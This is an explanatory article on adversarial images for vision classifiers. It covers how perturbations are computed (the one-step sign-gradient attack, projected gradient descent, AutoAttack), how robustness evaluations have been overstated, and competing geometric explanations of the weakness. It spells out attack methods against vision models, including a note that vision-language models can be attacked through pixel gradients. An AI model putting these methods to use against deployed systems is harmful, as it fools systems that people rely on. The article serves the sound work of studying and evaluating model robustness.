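# Adversarial images: small changes that people overlook and vision models do not

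## Adversarial images and how they are computed

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered so that a computer vision model gets it wrong. The alteration is usually tiny, and a person who compares the two versions will normally see the same thing in both. For each colour value in the picture, a program works out whether to raise or lower it to increase the model's error. Researchers call the full set of changes the perturbation.

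Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the effect to wide notice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network assign it to a different class of their choosing. The search succeeded for every network and picture they tried, even though such small changes don't alter what is in a picture. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of their altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

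Random noise lowers accuracy much less than computed changes do. On MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, computed changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that the altered digits also caused errors in networks trained on different data. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Altered digits computed on a network from one half caused only 5.9% errors on a network from the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size gave 2.7%. This effect, in which a perturbation computed on one model also fools another, is called transfer.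 It was hard to reconcile with the idea that each network simply had its own accidental flaws.

Computer security researchers reached a similar method in the same year. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how well a malware detector would work against an author who could alter the malware. They changed a sample in small steps that lowered the detector's score, and whenever it strayed further than a fixed distance from the original, they moved it back to that distance. They first tried this on a handwritten "3", and a linear classifier took the altered image for a "7" although it barely resembled one. They then tried it on malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't look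 inside the detector, and who trained a stand-in on only 100 files, did nearly as well.

Neural networks held up much better in these tests because, according to Biggio and colleagues, their scores were so flat in places that the search had no slope to follow and stopped before making progress. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones allowed the search to continue. The same problem recurred years later and misled many people about how robust their models were.

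Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that a few changes to the wording could get a readable spam email past a linear filter. Because of this earlier work, Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories that start the field with deep networks.

### A picture as a list of numbers

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

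A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class it knows. The class with the highest score is its answer. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. If p_y is 0.577, the loss is 0.55, and if p_y falls to 0.001, the loss is 6.9.

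During training, a program computes how the loss would change with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss would change with each value of the picture. The result is the gradient with respect to the input. For the photograph above, it is another list of 150,528 numbers. A positive entry means raising that colour value slightly will raise the loss, and a negative entry means lowering it slightly will. Computing the whole list takes little compute, just one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

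These methods are not limited to plain classifiers. A vision-language model, for example, takes images and text and answers in text. Its loss measures how far the answer is from a reference text, and that loss also has a gradient with respect to the image's pixel values.

### How much change counts as small

An attacker with no limit could turn any picture into any other, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation. They call this limit the budget and write it as ε. Stating a budget requires a way to measure that size, and researchers mostly use two.

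The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the image's 150,528 values may change by up to eight brightness levels. The L2 norm is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget limits this length, and the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many.

If all n values change by the full L∞ budget ε, the L2 length of the change is ε × √n. For the 224 × 224 photograph, √150,528 is about 388, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.2. A 32 × 32 colour image has only 3,072 values, so the same change per value gives an L2 length of about 1.74. The same L∞ budget therefore allows seven times the L2 length in the larger image, which people often miss when they compare robustness figures from small and large images.

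The conversion gives the length of the longest perturbation that fits inside the L∞ limit, but the two budgets aren't equivalent. An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 could also change 148 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched, which would make a small number of pixels conspicuous. The budgets in the table come from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which used them to re-test published defences. The L2 lengths are calculated from the L∞ limits and the image sizes, and the last row assumes ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224.

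| Images | Values per image | L∞ budget | L2 length if every value moves by the full L∞ budget | Separate L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits, 28 × 28, grey) | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | none |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 32 × 32) | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 224 × 224) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3 |

Papers also differ in units. Some write 8/255 as 0.031, and some write it as plain 8 on the 0–255 scale.

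A change can stay within the budget and still be visible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, say it is a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples must be imperceptible by definition. They define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. If it also had to be imperceptible, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition, because a change that altered a person's answer would be a change the person perceived. For the same reason, they don't define a mistake as a departure from human judgment. In practice, they count an altered image as misclassified if the model's label differs from the label that people gave the original, and they assume that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. In their own experiment they used a budget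 of 32 brightness levels, which people could notice on the screen.

### The one-step attack

Szegedy and colleagues chose the output they wanted and looked for the smallest change that produced it, which required a slow numerical search for each picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy instead fixed the size of the change and asked how much it could increase the model's error.

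For small changes δ, the loss behaves almost like a sum:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

Here x is the picture and g its gradient. An L∞ budget limits each value separately, so the best the attacker can do is to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction its gradient entry points. That gives the attack in one line:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient)

Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, not its size. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, so negligible changes across many pixels add up. Goodfellow and colleagues took this accumulation to be the underlying cause of adversarial images. With random noise, about as many changes lower the loss as raise it, so the sum is near zero.

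Their demonstration is the most famous picture in the field. GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, labelled an image "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists, reprints the picture with these figures. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store it. The panda shows how little change is enough when the attacker can feed numbers directly to the network, but it's a poor guide to what would happen to a picture that someone saved and sent.

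On handwritten digits, with the much larger budget of 0.25, the one-step attack made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images. A stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### Projected gradient descent

The one-step attack computes the gradient only once, at the original picture. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so when larger changes are allowed, the initial directions become unreliable. An attacker can correct for this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each one. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) traces this formulation to Biggio's work on PDF files and notes that later researchers reused it for images and deep networks.

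The version in general use comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each step is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(gradient at x_t) )

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection, which puts any value that has left the permitted range back at its edge. The name says "descent" although the attack drives the loss up, because mathematically it is descent on the negative of the loss.

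Suppose a colour value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack uses a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The value can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack begins at a random point in that range, say 103. While the gradient entry is positive, each step adds 2, taking the value to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient entry then turns negative because the other values have changed, the value drops to 106. The attack updates all the other values in the same way at each step. After a set number of steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed, and may start again from another random point.

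Taking more steps can make an attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues tested a network they had strengthened by adversarial training, which means training a model on perturbed images computed against it as it learns. In their formulation, an inner search finds the perturbation that maximises the loss on each image, and the outer training loop adjusts the weights to minimise that maximum. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With the same perturbation budget for each attack, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty.

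They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This was roughly right for their own networks but badly wrong for some networks built by others.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The ostrich pictures were targeted. The panda wasn't, although OpenAI describes its perturbation as calculated to make the model recognise a gibbon. The formula pushes away from "panda" and contains no gibbon at all. To get a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired wrong label into the loss and drives that loss down. (Biggio and Roli keep the word "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples,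 and call these errors "specific" and "generic". Most later work on images doesn't follow them.)

Targeted attacks can find more errors than untargeted ones, even when any wrong answer counts as a success. Croce and Hein aimed one of their attacks at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, this lowered accuracy more than the untargeted version did in 35 of 36 cases.

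In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. The two main ways to attack without a gradient are to query the model many times and keep the changes that help, or to compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Biggio and Roli add that a black-box attacker usually knows something about the model. For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it must have been trained on pictures of animals.

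Mądry and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker lacks access to the target network. Seven-step perturbations computed on their strengthened CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had gone through ordinary training only, just below its accuracy on unaltered images.

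### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under the strongest attacks that the testers tried within a perturbation budget. Ideally, it would be the share of images for which no permitted perturbation changes the answer, but nobody can check that directly. At 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in an image has up to 17 possible settings, so there are up to about 17^150,528 candidate images. Testers instead search for a perturbation that changes the answer and count the image as safe if they find none, so a better search can only lower the measured robust accuracy.

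Sometimes a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein report an MNIST network whose makers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The attacks brought it down to 93.96%, so the true value is between those two figures. For most models there is no useful lower bound, and how close the published figure is to the true value depends on the strength of the attack used.

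Some of those attacks were very weak. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced attacks that succeeded every time. Mądry and colleagues found a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7 after testing only the one-step attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

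The most common cause of such errors is the flat slope that had stopped Biggio's search in 2013. Croce and Hein explain how it arises with the cross-entropy loss. When the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, every entry of the gradient gets so close to zero that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant pushes the probabilities towards 1 without changing any of its answers, so a model can appear robust only because its scores are large. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published CIFAR-10 defence by 10, 100 and 1,000, the standard attack became far more effective.

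AutoAttack is their remedy. It is a fixed suite of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune, and it counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to ignore scale:

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

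Multiplying every score by ten leaves this unchanged. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradient, so it can still work where the slope is flat.

AutoAttack combines different kinds of attack because each kind fails badly against some defences. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the attack with a new loss. Another lost no accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack.

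Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its makers had used an attack that needed far more computation. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model dropped less, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Because it is the same for every model, an attack designed around a particular defence may do better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, the lowest figure that any attack has produced. It covered more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack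 Ensembles* (2022).

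## The view that high-dimensional geometry is the cause

A photograph classifier adds up contributions from 150,528 values, so changes too small to notice in any one of them can together change its answer by a large amount. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation along with the one-step attack. Later researchers proved that, under certain conditions, every classifier in a high-dimensional space has errors close to almost every input. The proofs are sound, but researchers dispute whether real photographs and networks meet the conditions.

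### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that misclassified images sit in tiny pockets scattered throughout image space, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. They thought the strong non-linearity of deep networks made such pockets possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear.

A linear classifier multiplies each value of the picture by a weight and adds up the products:

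score = Σ w_i x_i

A perturbation δ changes a linear model's score by Σ w_i δ_i. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so a one-step attack with an L∞ budget of ε moves the score by ε × Σ |w_i|.

Suppose each of the 150,528 weights has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and ε is 1/255, a single brightness level. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the products cancel. A sum of n random terms of equal size typically grows with √n, which is about 388 here, so the score moves by only about 388 × 0.01 / 255, or 0.015. Matching the signs therefore moves the score about 388 times as far, although both perturbations change every value by the same amount.

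Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat. A classifier that is 95% sure of "cat" then has a score of 2.94. The chosen perturbation lowers the score by 5.9 to −2.96, which is a probability of about 5%. The random one leaves the probability at 94.9%.

Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but their designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. A linear model responds only to the signal that matches its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger ones. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography". They also trained a digit classifier on images with random noise of the same size as the attack. It still misclassified 86.2% to 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, about as many as the same type of network trained without noise. The linear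 argument predicts this, since random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction.

### Why linearity alone is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unaltered picture also grows with the number of values. Suppose each value in the example above differs from mid-grey by 0.25, in the direction that raises the score. This picture would score 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.25, or about 376, more than a plain grey one, and a shift of 5.9 is only 1.6% of that. The percentage is ε divided by 0.25, whatever the number of values. Goodfellow's argument therefore needs a further premise, that ordinary pictures match the weights much less well than the perturbation does. If a picture matched them no better than random noise would, its score would grow only with √n, and the shift from the perturbation,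 which grows with n, would overtake it.

Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of image size on linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. They trained one classifier on 28 × 28 images and another on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200, which have more than 50 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing errors on 99% of the test digits required perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier for the larger images was no easier to fool.

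They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. Each picture is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near zero and weights the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also place that picture between the two classes. The example shows that a linear classifier need not have adversarial images, even on data with 10,000 dimensions.

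Real digits fall somewhere in between. The perturbations that fool a linear digit classifier are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. The ones that fool GoogLeNet are faint and look like noise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) raises another difficulty. If a network were linear across the whole perturbation budget, the one-step attack would be the best possible, but attacks with many steps do better, as they did on Mądry's strengthened network.

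### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is based on the fact that natural images take up only a thin part of image space. In a simplified picture, cats and dogs are points on a sheet of paper, cats on the left and dogs on the right, and the classifier's boundary is a wall passing through the sheet between them. An upright wall is as far from the points as it can be. If the wall tilts until it lies nearly flat on the paper, it still crosses the sheet along the same line and sorts every point as before, but each point is now very close to the wall, measured straight up or down from the paper. Up and down stand for directions in which natural images hardly vary, so ordinary test images don't reveal the tilt.

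For a linear classifier they worked out how many labels a tilt changes. If the data vary with variance v₁ across the boundary and v₂ in the direction of the tilt, and both follow a normal distribution, tilting from angle a to angle b changes this share of the labels:

(1/π) × [ arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan b) − arctan(√(v₂/v₁) · tan a) ]

With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.000001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of images, but it reduces the distance between a typical image and the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. The classifier becomes much easier to fool, although its accuracy is almost the same.

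Tanay and Griffin argue that training tilts the boundary through overfitting. A classifier can classify a few more training examples correctly by using directions in which the data barely vary, and this tilts its boundary. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, limits the tilt. Their classifier had the strongest adversarial examples when the penalty was weak. As the penalty became very strong, the classifier approached one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image, which they treat as the least vulnerable.

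The proofs and experiments behind this account concern linear classifiers, so they support it for deep networks only by analogy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends it to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt. The account does explain why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under attack. A random change rarely has much of its length in the one direction that leads to the boundary.

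### Concentration of measure

If the tilted-boundary account is right, better training could remove much of the weakness. Other arguments attribute the weakness to a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure, which means that almost every point lies close to any region that takes up a fair share of the space.

If one hemisphere of a three-dimensional ball of radius 1 is coloured red, about 55% of the ball's surface is red or within a distance of 0.1 of red. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, all but about one part in 70 million of the surface is. An isoperimetric inequality shows that if the red half has any other shape, at least as much of the surface is red or within 0.1 of red. So if a classifier divides a high-dimensional sphere into two halves, almost every point in each half lies near the other half, however the classifier draws its boundary.

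In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), often cited as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a task on which they could check the idea exactly. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping every point on its own sphere so that the correct answer couldn't change. This search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

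They also proved that if a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and n is the number of dimensions. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. Even one error in 10 million gives only 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained three very different networks on training sets of several sizes, and the distances they measured all came close to this limit.

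The limit applies only if the classifier makes some errors. A simpler network suited to the task learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, the same network got 325 of its 500 internal coefficients wrong and had adversarial examples again, although its estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another robust classifier for the same spheres, based on which points lie close together. On this task, the vulnerability comes from a tiny amount of remaining error, which in high dimensions affects nearly every point.

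Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument to a setting closer to images, a cube in which every value lies between 0 and 1. They take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With an L2 budget of ε, the image is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

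1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, so it measures how tightly they are concentrated. Images spread evenly over the whole cube have a U of 1. The result holds for every possible classifier.

Other theorems start from different assumptions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises several that apply to any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few regions of reasonable size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the theorems also differ in what they count as an adversarial example. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby input that gets a different label, even if the correct answer has changed too. Under this definition, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples where two classes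 meet. Other theorems assume that the classifier makes some errors, and count only those errors as adversarial examples.

### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

Shafahi's guarantee depends on U not being too large. For a 224 × 224 photograph and an L2 budget of 10, which is more than three times the usual ImageNet budget, the guarantee holds as long as U is below about 10²⁷⁴. In 150,528 dimensions, this is a very strict limit. If the images of a class used only 99.5% of the range of each value, U would already be more than 10³²⁷ and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Natural images are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

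Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that natural images may lie on thin surfaces where U is infinite, and that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images. They suggest adding a little random noise to each image, which spreads the class out, and applying the theorem to the results. This makes U finite, but not necessarily small enough for a useful bound. Their bound is also much weaker for the L∞ budgets that most papers use. With ε below 1, it usually guarantees nothing unless a class takes up a very small part of the cube.

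Shafahi and colleagues also questioned the role of dimension itself. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of values without adding information. They proved that the smallest perturbation able to defeat every classifier then doubles in L2 length, as the length of the image does, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack in principle. Ordinary training did produce more vulnerable classifiers on the enlarged digits, which they attributed to weak training. They then compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of values.

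Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice on MNIST. A simple convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3 from the test digits. They then constructed an artificial set of errors at the far end of the direction in which digits vary most. This set covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59, so errors on real digits can be about five times further away than this network's were, at a slightly higher error rate. When they used a direction in which digits hardly vary, the errors covered only 0.01% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 0.084. This is Tanay and Griffin's mechanism in real data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, raises the same reservations about applying the sphere result to photographs, and adds that human perception doesn't follow an L2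 or L∞ norm.

Human vision is further evidence that better classifiers of natural images are possible. Shafahi's theorem covers every way of sorting images into classes, including a person's, yet the perturbations that fool networks don't normally change what a person sees. People may still make errors on other images nearby, but nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system to look for them. High dimension alone can't explain why networks get these particular images wrong, since people usually get them right.

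### The link to errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided the problem of unknown image distributions by choosing a distribution they knew exactly, a single image plus random Gaussian noise. If the boundary near the image is flat, the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong determines the distance to the nearest error:

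distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the typical change to each value and μ is the error rate in the noise. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie much further out, at about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. So a model that fails on one in a hundred noisy copies at a distance of 5.54 must have an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions the noisy copies would lie at only 0.17, and nobody would find the nearby error surprising.

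Real networks followed this formula fairly well. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The formula was less accurate for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For a panda photograph, it predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph found a different wrong label at 0.024.

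They also applied a theorem that holds for any model. If a model gets a share μ of noisy images wrong, at least half of all the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Across five networks, the measured distances came close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors further from noisy images mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

The result from Ford and colleagues is the strongest geometric one, because it holds for the networks as they are and needs no assumptions about natural images. It explains why networks have errors so close to ordinary images, given their error rate in noise, but not why they make errors in noise at all. That still needs explaining, because people recognise noisy photographs much better than these networks do.

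A network can also look almost perfect in noise and still be easy to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how rarely random changes find an error. If the nearest error is at a distance ε, beyond a flat boundary, and a tester tries random changes of length up to δ in n dimensions, the chance that any one of them causes an error is at most

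½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

If a change to a CIFAR-10 image is ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, the chance that it causes a misclassification is about one in 10 million. The misclassified region can take up a tiny share of the space around an image and still come very close to it.

In experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, attacks succeeded on about 90% of test images in a typical pair. Each of these images then received 2,000 random perturbations. When the perturbations were up to twice as long as the smallest attack found, at least one changed the label for 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. If the decision boundary were flat, each perturbation at ten times the length would have a one in 10 million chance of changing the label, so 2,000 tries should almost never succeed. Either real boundaries curve,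 or the search missed closer errors. On ImageNet photographs, which have many more dimensions, perturbations up to ten times as long changed the label for only 2.5% of the images with one network and 1.4% with another.

These results are consistent with Ford's once the lengths are compared. With a flat boundary, noise more than 20 times as long as the smallest attack gives an error rate of 1%, and noise ten times as long causes almost no errors. For the same reason, random noise rarely undoes an attack that has gone well past the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves an image by only about 0.1 in any one direction, so it brings an altered image that is 0.23 beyond a flat boundary back across it about once in a hundred tries.

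When Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images, accuracy dropped a lot and attacks succeeded nearly as often as before. Ford and colleagues had found that training with noise moved errors further from the images on average. But the two groups measured different things, and errors can move somewhat further away while most images remain open to attack.

### Perceptual manifolds

In a March 2026 paper, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also attribute adversarial images to high dimension, but they look for that high dimension in the network rather than in the images or the space around them. A manifold is a surface inside a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all images that the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9.

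To draw a sample from this set, Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of random noise. They compute the gradient of the network's "cat" log-probability, take a small step that raises it, and reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. They repeat this until the probability passes 0.9. They draw up to a million samples this way to estimate how many dimensions the set has.

They used two estimates. The participation ratio takes the variance λ of the samples along each of their main directions and computes

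(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

One estimate of dimension, based on variance, gives 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. The two-nearest-neighbours method instead compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in high dimensions. This method needs a very large number of samples to be accurate, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

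| Model | Values per image | Participation ratio: network's class | Participation ratio: natural images | Two nearest neighbours: network's class | Two nearest neighbours: natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | at least 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
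| Standard ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. It gives no class probabilities, so Salvatore and colleagues used its similarity score between image and text, with a threshold of 0.6. The set of images that scored above the threshold for a meaningless string of letters had the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and images sampled from both sets looked like noise.

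Their explanation of adversarial images is that the network's "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, so any picture of a dog lies close to it. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions inside a cube with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

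where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, their simulation gave a squared distance of about 500 when d was small and about 50 when the ellipsoid had all the dimensions.

They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower in dimension and further from random noise. Squared distances ranged from near zero to about 600. The pattern also held on ImageNet. When they started from natural images instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter but closely followed the same order. For a few classes of the most robust networks, where the participation ratio fell to about 80 to 300, the samples began to look like recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

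The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that high dimension is the cause, because the samples start as random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network needs only a small push to call noise a cat, the finished sample is still almost entirely noise, and a million such samples will have the dimension of noise. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 130,800 in 150,528. These are almost exactly the figures for the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For such networks, the measured dimension mostly reflects how short a push from noise is enough. Needing only a short push is close to a definition of being easy to attack, so the dimension should fall as robustness rises.

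Salvatore and colleagues also compare networks with people unevenly. They compare images they reached from noise with photographs from a dataset, which are only a small part of what a person would call a cat. Strictly, if a network gives any images a "cat" probability above 0.9, the set of all such images has the full 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The same is true of people, who still see a cat after faint noise is added to a photograph. With CLIP, the threshold of 0.6 excludes ordinary photographs, which typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption.

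The 0.9 threshold is also more demanding for robust networks. Standard networks often give at least 95% probability to photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones give only 60% to 70%. The optimisation therefore has to push a robust network well beyond its usual confidence, which could lengthen the path from noise and lower the dimension of the samples. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks whose gradients were of little use to the search, and the search failed for two combinations of network and class.

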